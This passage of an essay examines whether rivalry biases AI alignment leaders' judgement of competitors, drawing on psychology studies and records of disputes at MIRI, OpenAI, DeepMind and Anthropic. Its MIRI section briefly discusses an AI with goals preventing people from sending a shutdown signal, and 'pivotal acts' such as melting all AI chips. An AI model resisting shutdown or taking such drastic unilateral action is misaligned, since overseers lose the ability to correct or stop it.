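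Even in this field, credit depended on how well known a laboratory was as well as on who came first. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one got 65% of the two papers' citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. This fits the theoretical argument in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) that the way news of discoveries spreads can put some scientists at a disadvantage under the priority rule. A newcomer who moves to approach B and succeeds may therefore get less credit than Kitcher's model predicts.

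### What happens when competitors review one another

*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) directly tested whether competition makes people less fair to one another. In the experiment, 144 people drew pictures on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. The pictures stood in for scientific papers and the exhibitions for journals. In each round, every participant scored three other people's pictures from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them, and pictures with high scores went on display. Some participants earned a fixed sum for each displayed picture, while others had to share the reward with the other successful artists, so each success by someone else left less for them.

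Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, as Kitcher might have hoped, but it also made the reviews less fair. According to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, Balietti's own account of the experiment in The Conversation, some reviewers deliberately gave low scores to people who had submitted to the same exhibition as they had. Reviewers also agreed with one another less.

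The researchers then asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures. The outsiders didn't find the competitive group's work significantly more creative. Competing reviewers rejected more pictures, but the ones they accepted were no better on average, because they also rejected more of the good ones. Reviewers who weren't competing accepted more poor work.

Different rules might produce better results. A later study of the same kind, *Stratified Reward Structures and Competition in Markets for Creative Production*, used tiered rewards. The top tier attracted many submissions and its standards stayed high, although people who fell behind were more likely to drop out.

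The art experiment is good evidence that competition can make reviewers unfair, but not that personal rivalry makes them deceive themselves. Reviewers can lower a competitor's score on purpose while privately admiring the picture. The reviewers in the experiment also didn't know whose work they were marking down, so their unfairness didn't depend on a personal rivalry. Research directors who apply to the same funder have a similar reason to be harsh, and their harshness would not show that they had deceived themselves. Still, if an unfair review causes a good method to lose its funding, the harm is the same whether the reviewer was lying or self-deceived.

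The view that competition does more good than harm depends on other people correcting such verdicts. Kitcher could take this for granted because he assumed that everyone would recognise a correct answer, which is nearly true for a protein structure but not for an alignment method. Suppose the researcher considering B expects the others to dismiss a real success there one time in ten. Her expected credit drops from 0.1725 to about 0.155, and she stays on A. With other numbers she might choose B despite more unfairness, but the example shows that researchers who expect unfair verdicts may pursue less varied work, so defenders of competition can't treat those verdicts as just a harm that variety outweighs.

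She might move anyway, out of stubbornness or because she cares more about the problem than about credit. But rewarding people for trying different approaches doesn't ensure that anyone will judge the results fairly, because the people best qualified to recognize B's success would be the three who chose A.

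## Whether a threat to standing changes people's judgement

The charge against the director assumes that another group's success threatens her standing and that the threat makes her harder to convince. Psychologists have plenty of evidence that people who are about to be outdone treat others worse. But most of their experiments measured what people did or recommended, while the second assumption is about what people believe.

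### Holding other people back

In an experiment published in 1980, Abraham Tesser and Jonathan Smith tested how people treat friends who might outdo them. Participants came with a friend and played a word-guessing game, choosing clues that ranged from easy to hard for the friend and for strangers. Tesser and Smith told some participants that the task measured important verbal skills and told others that it was only a game. Participants gave their friends harder clues than they gave strangers if they had been told it measured important skills, and easier clues if they had been told it was only a game.

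Tesser explained such results with his theory of self-evaluation maintenance. When someone close to us does well at something we don't care about, we feel better about ourselves because we share in the glory. But when they do well at the thing we pride ourselves on, the comparison hurts, and it hurts more the closer they are. We also tend to compare ourselves with people like us. *Self, Culture and Social Comparisons*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a casual tennis player who compares her game with another casual player's, not a professional's. On this theory, the director should be delighted when an old friend drafts a good law on AI audits, but much less pleased when the same friend builds a good detector.

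The clue experiment shows only a change in behaviour. Participants didn't judge anyone's work, and those who chose hard clues for their friends presumably knew that the clues were hard. The equivalent in alignment research would be withholding a useful tip from a former colleague. Tesser's theory does allow for changes of mind, since a person can also escape a painful comparison by deciding that the task doesn't matter or by becoming less close to the friend. A director who lost interest in detectors soon after someone else built one would fit the theory as well as a director who disparaged the detector.

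Thirty years later, Tesser helped to show that a similar motive affects the advice people give. *Tainted recommendations* (Garcia, Song and Tesser, 2010) described a social comparison bias, the tendency to recommend against people who would surpass us in the area where we excel. In one of the studies, participants imagined having a job whose main attraction was either pay or decision-making power, and then advised on what to offer a new recruit. The Psychologist reported that those with high pay tended to suggest offering decision-making power, and those with decision-making power tended to suggest high pay. Participants also said that their own perk would matter most to their self-esteem.

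Someone who already has the high salary may have innocent reasons to give that advice. They may think it fair for the newcomer to get something else, or doubt that the company can afford two such salaries. But Garcia and colleagues also found the bias in a real decision, so it doesn't depend entirely on how people imagine an office.

This is a change in recommendation, and it fits the narrow claim less well than it first seems to. Someone who keeps out a candidate because they would be surpassed has noticed how good the candidate is. They may not notice their motive, though, and Garcia and colleagues believe people do this unwittingly. The researchers also suggest this could help explain why some excellent departments decline, as members protect their own standing at the expense of the department's.

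The result probably transfers quite directly to alignment groups, because their leaders hire people and advise funders. The director might keep appointing good engineers and writers but never anyone who could build a better detector than hers. Her group would then get worse at the work it is known for, even if she judged every published paper fairly. However, the bias should be limited to the area in which a leader already excels, so the result gives no reason to expect her to block people whose strengths lie elsewhere.

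### Ideas from colleagues and ideas from competitors

People may also refuse to learn from someone who threatens them. *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (Menon, Thompson and Choi, 2006) compared how people respond to good ideas from a rival in their own organisation and from a rival at a competing one. The participants were MBA students, according to a Chicago Booth article of the same title about the research. They wrote about their own rivals, rated how they felt about them, and said how much time and money they would spend learning from a rival and how likely they would be to use the rival's ideas.

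A greater threat from a colleague made people avoid the colleague's knowledge more, while a greater threat from an outside competitor made them more eager to know what the competitor was doing.

A second study looked for the reason and found that people expected to lose more personal status by using a colleague's idea than by using a competitor's, and valued the colleague's idea less as a result. People who borrow from a colleague look like followers, but they look alert if they borrow from another company. In *Management Insights* (2006), a collection of short summaries for managers, Menon and colleagues pointed out that managers may spend company money on acquiring outside knowledge that is already available inside the company.

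In the last study, participants first wrote a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. It made them less defensive about colleagues' ideas but also less interested in outsiders' ideas. Menon and colleagues think that people who feel secure no longer see learning from a competitor as necessary for survival. If so, a secure leader would be fairer to other teams in her own company but less curious about the work of rival companies.

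It is hard to tell from these results whether people's beliefs changed. Menon and colleagues measured how much people would pay for an idea and whether they would use it, and a person might avoid an idea she thinks is excellent because she would lose a promotion by using it. The effect of self-affirmation suggests that career calculations aren't the whole explanation, since writing about one's good qualities doesn't change who gets promoted. But the writing might make people care less about promotion, and they could then use a colleague's idea without thinking any better of it.

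Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, used two case studies and a survey and found that managers, like students, prefer outside ideas. Status may not be the only reason managers do so. They hear about everything that goes wrong with a colleague's project but usually see a competitor's only once it is finished. A safety team at an AI company could likewise think less of another team at the same company because it has watched that team's experiments fail.

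More recent experiments came closer to measuring belief, because everyone rated the same idea. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How different types of envy affect workplace ideas* (2026) describes three experiments that Jungmin Choi and a co-author ran with 1,374 people recruited online. In the first, participants imagined that they designed products for an appliance company and that a colleague's idea had won a place in an important project. The idea was a refrigerator with rotating shelves that let people reach the food at the back. Some participants read that the colleague deserved this success and had what it takes to be a great product developer. Others read that neither was true. A control group rated the refrigerator without reading a story.

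The first story was meant to produce benign envy, a wish to catch up with the envied person, and the second to produce malicious envy, a wish to bring that person down. People who read the second story rated the refrigerator as less creative, while those who read the first rated it about the same as the control group did. Being outdone therefore distorted people's judgement only when the success looked undeserved.

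Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a rival group deserved its success. If a project's director thinks a rival group got lucky, or won its grants by exaggerating, she will probably be more likely to underrate its detector than if she admires the group and wishes she had built the detector first.

The experiment has the same weakness as those that used political party labels to stand in for loyalty. Participants in the malicious condition had just learned that the colleague wasn't a very good developer, so it was reasonable for them to expect a worse idea. The third experiment partly addresses this. The researchers told some participants that they fitted in well at the company and that their co-workers shared their views about its direction, and told others the reverse. The gap between the two kinds of envy was smaller among people who felt that they belonged. If the low ratings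 were only a sensible inference from the colleague's lack of talent, it isn't obvious why belonging would have narrowed the gap.

There is some evidence that a threat to standing can lower people's opinion of an idea, but it comes from people with no special knowledge of refrigerators and nothing to lose. Leaders of alignment projects have more at stake, which should make their motives stronger. They also know more about the subject they are judging. That kind of knowledge should make a person harder to fool about refrigerators, but it may help less with a question like whether a detector will work on systems that nobody has built.

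### Which rivals should alignment leaders resist?

Menon and colleagues' result implies that leaders do not undervalue all their rivals' work, and that some rivals are likely to get extra attention. Applying the result to alignment requires deciding who counts as a colleague, which is difficult because the field's organisations are closely connected. The director and the head of the other group have different employers, but they may have the same funder and former boss, and they post on the same forum.

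Menon and colleagues argued that a colleague's idea is threatening because the people whose respect one wants will see who borrowed from whom. If they are right, whether two leaders have the same audience should matter more than whether they have the same employer. The two directors have the same audience, so each would probably resist the other's ideas much as rivals for one promotion do.

The heads of large AI companies are closer to being true competitors. They compete for customers and staff, and one can adopt another's safety method without appearing to lose standing. They will therefore probably watch each other's safety work closely, and more closely the more they fear each other. Amodei's report that companies took an interest in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it fits this prediction. If so, rivalry hinders the spread of safety methods less between the companies that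 build the most powerful systems than among small research groups or between teams inside a single company.

However, a company can use an idea without admitting that it is good. Menon and colleagues' participants wanted to learn from outside competitors, but they may not have wanted to praise them. If a company quietly copied a competitor's method while disparaging it in public, it would learn from its rival but mislead everyone else about the method's value.

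Researchers' moves between organisations offer a way to test the prediction. Suppose a researcher leaves one AI company for another, and her old team keeps working on the same problem. Her ideas haven't changed, but she is now an external rival instead of an internal one. If Menon and colleagues are right, her former teammates should become more willing to build on her published work after she leaves. If they had ignored it because they thought it rested on the wrong assumptions about alignment, her departure should make no difference. The test wouldn't be clean, because some departures are bitter, and former teammates may cite her because they can no longer ask her in person.

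Many alignment researchers feel that they are on the same side, and this could protect them from malicious envy, as fitting in at the company protected participants in the third experiment. But those participants read that their colleagues agreed with them about the company's direction, while alignment researchers disagree strongly about their field's. Cambridge Judge Business School also notes a competing view that a strong shared identity makes people more anxious about their rank within the group.

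### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Experiments on students can't show what established researchers do over a career. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, which would suggest that they resist it strongly until then. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that studies have found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. This counts somewhat against the narrow claim. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that scientists have too much to lose by ignoring a true revolution, and that personal standing matters more in ordinary research, where no single result settles the argument. If so, standing should matter more in most alignment research, which is of this ordinary kind.

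"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used a program that finds articles with similar wording and subject keywords to identify 3,076 small areas in which these scientists had recently worked. It compared these with more than 31,000 similar areas in which an equally eminent scientist was still alive, leaving the eminent scientists' own papers out of the count of papers in each area.

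After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the scientist's area than they otherwise would have, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. Within five years, this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline. The extra papers were also unusually good, if later citations are a fair guide.

| How often other scientists later cited the paper | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
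|---|---|
| Bottom quarter of all papers | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top quarter, excluding the top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5%, excluding the top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all the growth was in work that other scientists later used. The new papers dealt with the area's central questions, but they drew on newer ideas from outside the area and mostly did not cite its earlier work. They seldom overturned what the star had believed.

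Azoulay and colleagues then asked whether the stars had been blocking these people. Few stars could have done so, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on a panel that reviewed grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. The effect was larger when the star had been more prominent. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% after the death of a star with an above-average number of citations, and by about 4% after the death of a less-cited one. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the mere presence of a dominant figure had discouraged non-collaborators.

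A star scientist's friends may have actually blocked outsiders from the field after the star died. Outsiders published about 14% more after the death, except in areas where the star's collaborators had often sat on NIH panels, where they did not publish more. Outsiders also seemed to stay away from close-knit areas, whose members mostly wrote papers with one another. Azoulay and colleagues regard this part of the evidence as suggestive, because areas with powerful or close-knit members could differ from others in many ways.

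The study measured behaviour, mostly that of people other than the star, and has no record of what any star thought of anyone's work. Outsiders might have stayed away because they expected an unfair hearing, or because they expected the star to get every good result first. Azoulay and colleagues found the largest growth in areas where the star had been losing momentum, which makes it less likely that the stars were simply too productive to compete with.

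The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the area before, which counts against a strong version of the rivalry view. If stars had been holding back their closest competitors with unfair verdicts, those competitors should have done well once the stars were gone. Perhaps the competitors were already working as hard as they could, but it doesn't look as if the stars had been holding them back.

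The main lesson for alignment is that a prominent leader could narrow the field without judging anyone unfairly. A young researcher with an unusual idea for a detector might look at the director's seven years of work and choose another subject, without the director ever knowing. The effect also came mostly from stars who died relatively young, so old people clinging to old ideas can't explain it.

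The size of such an effect in alignment is hard to guess. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams or very expensive equipment, and they leave open whether the results apply to research in companies. Alignment includes both tiny non-profits and companies with enormous computing budgets. Azoulay and colleagues add that keeping people out may even help a new field, because it lets those inside build on shared assumptions. The deaths also did not make the newcomers more productive overall, because they wrote correspondingly less in the areas they had come from.

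### Reviewers who know the work best

The economist Danielle Li studied judgements more directly by examining how scientists on NIH panels treated applications close to their own research. The director is in the same position when she judges the rival detector. For a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li assembled records of almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

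To estimate how good the rejected applications were, Li matched applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards and counted the citations. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, so they often publish it whether or not they get the money.

She also had to make sure that applicants with close reviewers weren't just better scientists, since good work gets cited more. Each panel had permanent members, who served for four years, and temporary ones, who had less influence over its decisions. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members, but by different numbers of permanent ones. Two such applicants should be about equally good, but the one cited by more permanent members had close reviewers with more influence.

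Expertise and bias therefore affect an application's chances differently. Expert reviewers can tell good applications from bad ones, so they raise the chances of strong applications and lower those of weak ones. A biased reviewer raises both or lowers both. Some invented chances of getting a grant illustrate the difference.

| Who reviews the application | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
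| Someone from another area | 10% | 20% |
| An unbiased expert | 5% | 25% |
| An expert who favours their own area | 8% | 28% |
| An expert who resents competitors | 2% | 22% |

Li found the pattern in the third row. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a sizeable improvement in the application would have. Panels were also much better at recognising quality among these applicants. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), reached the same general conclusion, that evaluators are both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. Excluding close reviewers would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

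On average, the reviewers favoured applicants whose work was close to their own, which is the opposite of the bias in the narrow claim. Li had allowed for the possibility that they would mark down applicants they saw as competitors. The reviewers may have wanted more money and attention for their own area, or they may sincerely have found it more interesting. Li quotes one reviewer, a neurotoxicology specialist, who admitted to thinking that anyone who wasn't doing neurotoxicology wasn't doing interesting science.

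This is serious evidence against the idea that experts generally disparage work in their own area, but it doesn't rule out unfairness to particular rivals. People cite allies as well as competitors, and a reviewer who was generous to nine allies and harsh to one rival would look generous on average. Li could not check for this because the NIH had destroyed the records of individual reviewers' scores for each application. The reviewers were also helping to allocate money that could benefit their whole area, whereas in the art exhibition experiment, where reviewers marked competitors down, a competitor's success directly reduced the reviewer's own reward.

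Some evidence also suggests that experts judge work close to their own more harshly. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers gave lower marks to proposals closer to their own expertise. If those reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading, personal rivalry can't have been the cause. They may have seen more flaws, as the director did when she found one within an hour. Li's reviewers, who knew the applicants' names, were more generous to nearby work, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that knowing the names makes experts kinder.

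In the invented figures, a strong application does slightly better with the resentful expert (22%) than with the fair-minded outsider (20%), because the expert can see how good it is. With more resentment or less expertise, the application would do better with the outsider. Still, showing that the director is biased isn't enough to show that a neutral person's opinion of the detector is worth more than hers.

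Li's results concern recommendations, and the model in her draft shows why it is so difficult to get from those to beliefs. In the model, a reviewer supports a nearby application if

expected quality > U − B

where U is the value of the best alternative use of the money and B is the private benefit that the reviewer gets if the application succeeds. The reviewer isn't deceived about anything. Suppose that U is 70 on a scale of 100. A reviewer with a B of 5 will support anything she expects to score above 65. A reviewer who would lose by a rival's success has a negative B, and if it is −5 she will demand a score above 75.

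Suppose another reviewer has no private stake but sincerely underrates her rival's work by five points. She supports an application only if she rates it above 70, so an unbiased reader would have to rate it above 75. She and the resentful reviewer would make the same decision about every application and give a funder the same answer about the detector, but only she fits the narrow claim. To tell them apart, someone would have to pay them for accurate private estimates, as Thaler paid his participants. The resentful reviewer would then give the true figure and collect the money, while the self-deceived one would still give too low a figure and earn less.

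## What the record of AI organisations shows

Nobody has paid the heads of AI organisations for accurate private estimates of one another's work, so the nearest substitute is what they said when they weren't addressing the public. Some of these remarks have come out through a lawsuit, a leaked memo and a published transcript. They are useful because they are less likely than public statements to be tactical.

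For each episode, the questions are what a leader said or did about a rival, what the documents establish, and whether bias, the AI race or honest disagreement best explains the leader's behaviour.

### MIRI's plan to build a safe AI

MIRI originally meant to build a safe AI itself. In a video online by 2011, Yudkowsky said that someone had to do it and that "'Someone' is us". Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, was less sure. In MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he wrote that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on a new mission statement. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human AI with humane goals. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI wouldn't need to build one, and noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of building AI first.

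This plan would have appealed to someone who wanted glory, but also to a modest person who thought nobody else was taking the danger seriously, which was nearly true in MIRI's early years. The plan alone is therefore weak evidence about bias. Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that other people couldn't do the work are better evidence, and he had to defend them in a long argument with three critics.

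MIRI dates the meeting to 27 October 2013. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI and then left to start Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He didn't insist that MIRI build the AI itself, but he had never had much hope of approaching an ordinary AI project late in its work and handing over results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to have been careful from the start.

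Karnofsky thought building a safe AI was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that MIRI should try to turn the problem into an academic field. He also asked whether Yudkowsky needed to be in charge. Yudkowsky said he would like the academic plan much better if he could picture how everyone might learn to build a safe AI without anyone learning to build an unsafe one five years earlier. A person with no interest in credit could make this argument, because it is about which kind of AI people learn to build first.

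Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people's ideas is closer to the narrow claim. He said that people who invented schemes for safe AI didn't try to break them the way computer security experts would. Karnofsky replied that academics criticise their own ideas all the time and would do so here once they took the problem seriously. Amodei thought the argument was circular because all of Yudkowsky's evidence that he had an unusual skill came from the field whose importance they were debating. He asked for an example from any other field and didn't get one. Yudkowsky said he had no firm theory of why others failed, and that he trusted his observation of their failures more than any explanation for them.

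But Steinhardt questioned the observation too. He said that Yudkowsky seemed to judge people's ability by how far they agreed with things Yudkowsky considered obvious and settled. Yudkowsky answered that he could see how it would look that way from the outside, but that it didn't look that way from the inside. His answer doesn't show whether he was biased, because people would say the same thing either way.

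Steinhardt also complained that, several times that day, someone had attributed a ridiculous statement to another person, and it had turned out to be more sensible when they looked it up. One such dispute concerned Karnofsky's suggestion that a powerful AI might work like Google Maps, showing people a plan and leaving them to decide whether to follow it. Karnofsky said he had taken pains to present this as a possibility that MIRI should consider, not as a design. Yudkowsky remembered it as sounding much more like a design, and said he found such disclaimers "fundamentally unconvincing".

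Other parts of the transcript are evidence against bias. MIRI had publicised a puzzle called the Löbian obstacle, which concerns how a system that reasons by formal proof could trust a successor that reasons the same way. Yudkowsky told his visitors that the puzzle might never matter to a real AI, and that he valued it mainly because it was precise enough for other people to work on. A leader who overrated his own group's work would be unlikely to say this. He was also enthusiastic about Christiano's idea for getting around the obstacle, but Christiano was then working on a problem that MIRI had posed, and even a biased leader would probably welcome work that built on his own. Yudkowsky was much more critical of Christiano's thoughts about how an AI could work out what people would want after long reflection. Steinhardt thought this unfair, since Christiano had never presented them as a finished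 solution.

Towards the end, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed how to build an AI that pursues goals but still lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suspected that known techniques would be enough, and proposed a program that stops whenever it reads a certain signal. Yudkowsky objected that this avoided the difficulty, because an AI with goals would have a reason to prevent people from sending the signal. He had dismissed one proposal after another, but for a reason that Steinhardt could check. It convinced Steinhardt that there was a hard version of the problem, though he thought that researchers should solve other problems first.

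Steinhardt expected companies to have strong incentives to work out how an AI could learn what to value, but he couldn't name anyone working on it. Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years. Within about ten years, alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were training language models on people's ratings of their answers. Yudkowsky might reply that this isn't the problem he meant, since he had expected commercial work to deal only with easier versions. Still, he seems to have underestimated how much effort others would make. The narrow claim predicts this kind of mistake, but a general pessimist would also make it without feeling threatened by anybody.

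Yudkowsky said he wanted to be ready to change his mind. He imagined learning that the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, had a secret project on safe AI that was far ahead of MIRI. He said he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on it. This is to his credit, but Menon and colleagues' experiments suggest that the same news would have been harder to accept about someone who shared MIRI's admirers and donors.

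### Whether DeepMind could be persuaded

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has described a later conversation about DeepMind. Taylor had suggested persuading people there to care about alignment. By her account, MIRI's leaders, including Yudkowsky and Soares, told her that this was naive because DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons to. They said it was therefore reasonable for MIRI to develop its own forerunners of AGI and compete. Taylor took this to mean that she should regard people at other AI organisations as impossible to reason with.

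Yudkowsky did not remember saying this and thought it didn't sound like him, though he added that his memory for such things is bad. He said he considered Hassabis better informed than many people, and was even more positive about Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder. He suggested he might instead have said, for example, that Hassabis might not be able to overrule Google's chief executive, or that DeepMind had recruited many researchers who would protest if they could publish less. But he agreed that he would have built AGI first if he could, and said he had never been shy about it.

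Taylor then added that the conversation had taken place at a research retreat. She believed that Soares had reported Hassabis as saying he couldn't stop DeepMind's researchers from publishing dangerous work even if he tried. Yudkowsky said that this could well have happened, but he thought a nuanced discussion at a retreat, with people from outside MIRI in the room, was very different from what her first account had suggested. Taylor answered that the other two people she remembered being there had worked at MIRI at the time.

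They were both relying on memory, with no written record of what people said on the couches. Memory can be badly wrong about conversations like this. In January 2026 a commenter on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* withdrew a description of some Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger from about 2016 to 2018, after finding the originals and seeing that the description got important details wrong.

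In both accounts, the conversation was about what DeepMind would do, and nobody mentioned the quality of its alignment research. In Yudkowsky's version, he thought well of DeepMind's leaders but doubted that they could control their organisation, and the race explains that doubt without any bias. Taylor's version leaves more room for bias, since the belief that DeepMind was beyond persuasion would have suited people who already wanted to build AGI first. But even in her version, they had a reason for the belief, which they thought came from Hassabis.

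Yudkowsky had also helped DeepMind get started by introducing its founders to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). Dai looked online for Yudkowsky's reasons and found none. People don't usually find investors for their rivals, so either Yudkowsky felt no rivalry or he didn't yet see DeepMind as a competitor.

### The argument over what MIRI had planned

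Dai's essay reopened an old debate about MIRI's plan. Dai argued that the plan was bad even given what people knew around 2013, because a small team could never be confident it had found every hidden danger. Dai added that most of the world wouldn't have trusted the team, and that its example would predictably encourage others to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that everyone had known the plan was very bad, but its supporters thought every other plan was worse. He also doubted that Hassabis had ever worried about MIRI building AI first.

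People then disagreed about what the plan had been. Dai had described it as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to "world-altering" after a discussion with Taylor and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, said their plan had always seemed to be to make technical progress, create a large public field of research and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Taylor replied that people at MIRI had discussed "pivotal acts", single interventions drastic enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, such as melting all the world's AI chips. She thought it was unclear how far MIRI had meant to carry one out itself. Dai observed that it now took hard-to-find evidence to establish what everyone on LessWrong had known 12 years earlier.

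A group that plans to shut down everyone else's projects may be acting out of rivalry, or it may sincerely believe that any careless project would kill everybody and not care who gets the credit. The plan can do harm in either case. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch, who once worked at MIRI, argued that a belief in forcibly stopping all other AGI projects damages the institutions that hold it.

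MIRI's later conduct is better evidence about its leaders' judgement. Dai worried in 2012 that a team like this would be unable to give up, but MIRI did. In 2020 it reported that a line of research begun in 2017 had made little progress and that its senior staff had become pessimistic about it, and it later turned to campaigning for an international halt. Habryka gave MIRI credit for this, and even Dai, who considers Yudkowsky overconfident, praised him for being able to change his mind eventually. MIRI's leaders could evidently admit that their approach had failed. But they concluded that alignment was too hard for anyone to solve in time, so they didn't have to concede anything to a rival.

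### OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they were afraid of what DeepMind, which belonged to Google, might do. Some of their emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. OpenAI launched that December. Two months later, Musk told its other leaders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the same email, he said that DeepMind was obviously making major progress, as one would expect given how talented its people were.

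Musk therefore rated his rival's ability highly and was very suspicious of its intentions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this combines high enmity with an accurate view of the other team's capability. His suspicion may have been unfair, but no one could check whether it was.

The founders soon became just as suspicious of one another. In September 2017 they were negotiating over setting up a company, which could raise more money than a charity, and Musk wanted control of it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, so it would be a mistake to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. The email suggests that OpenAI's founders distrusted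 anyone who might end up in charge of AGI, even Musk, their ally and funder. That distrust is enough to explain their fear of DeepMind, without any personal rivalry with Hassabis.

Musk left OpenAI's board early in 2018. That year, OpenAI promised in its Charter's stop-and-assist clause to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. In December, Musk told his former colleagues that he put their chance of being relevant next to DeepMind at 0% without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He may not have been wrong, since OpenAI soon got a dramatic change in resources from Microsoft. If the forecast was the serious misjudgement it appears to be, a believer in the narrow claim could say that Musk underrated the people he had just fallen out with, while a critic could say that he overrated an old rival.

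Musk's lawsuit was decided on timing, so it settled nothing about motive. Musk sued in 2024 and accused Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) explained that his case depended on whether the founders' early messages had created a formal charitable trust and whether Altman and Brockman had violated it. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

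Each side had accused the other of bad motives. Musk said that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit "a case of sour grapes" and suggested that Musk had sued only because ChatGPT succeeded without him (Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*). Altman also accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury decided the case on a filing deadline, so it didn't have to choose between these accounts.

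The evidence in the case revealed more about what the founders wanted. In private notes from 2017, Brockman wrote about getting free of Musk and asked what would take his own fortune to $1 billion. OpenAI said Musk's side had quoted such passages out of context. Even on the least flattering reading, the passages show that Brockman wanted money and independence, which is different from misjudging a competitor.

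### The split that produced Anthropic

The best account of how Anthropic's founders fell out with OpenAI comes from two Wall Street Journal reporters, whose article To Vima republished in 2026. They relied on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and with people close to the leaders. Many of them have a side in the quarrel, and they were recalling events up to ten years old.

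Some of the disputes were about principle. In 2017 a policy adviser whom Dario Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could help companies and governments to coordinate. Brockman saw this as the basis for a fundraising plan in which OpenAI would sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to countries such as Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning. Someone could reasonably hold that view of the sale whatever they felt about Brockman.

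Other disputes were about status. Amodei's team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed that Brockman had discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast despite contributing less to it than Amodei had, and angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama. He also fought to keep Brockman off the language model project. At a staff meeting he gave several reasons, including that Alec Radford, whose research had laid the groundwork for the models, didn't want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified and felt that senior executives were using his preferences in their own fight with each other.

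In November 2019 Altman emailed the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president of research. He said Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

People rarely ask for such a promise unless they think someone is already doing what it rules out, so Altman probably thought Amodei had been too harsh about colleagues' projects. The same email dealt with Amodei's publicity, which fits the narrow claim that concern for standing makes leaders harsh. But the email is Altman's summary, and he was a party to the quarrel. He also describes the projects as ones Amodei didn't believe in, which would be true if Amodei had honestly concluded that they wouldn't work. The later success of language models, which Amodei had backed, suggests that he was a good judge of research, but it doesn't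 show that he was fair to every alternative.

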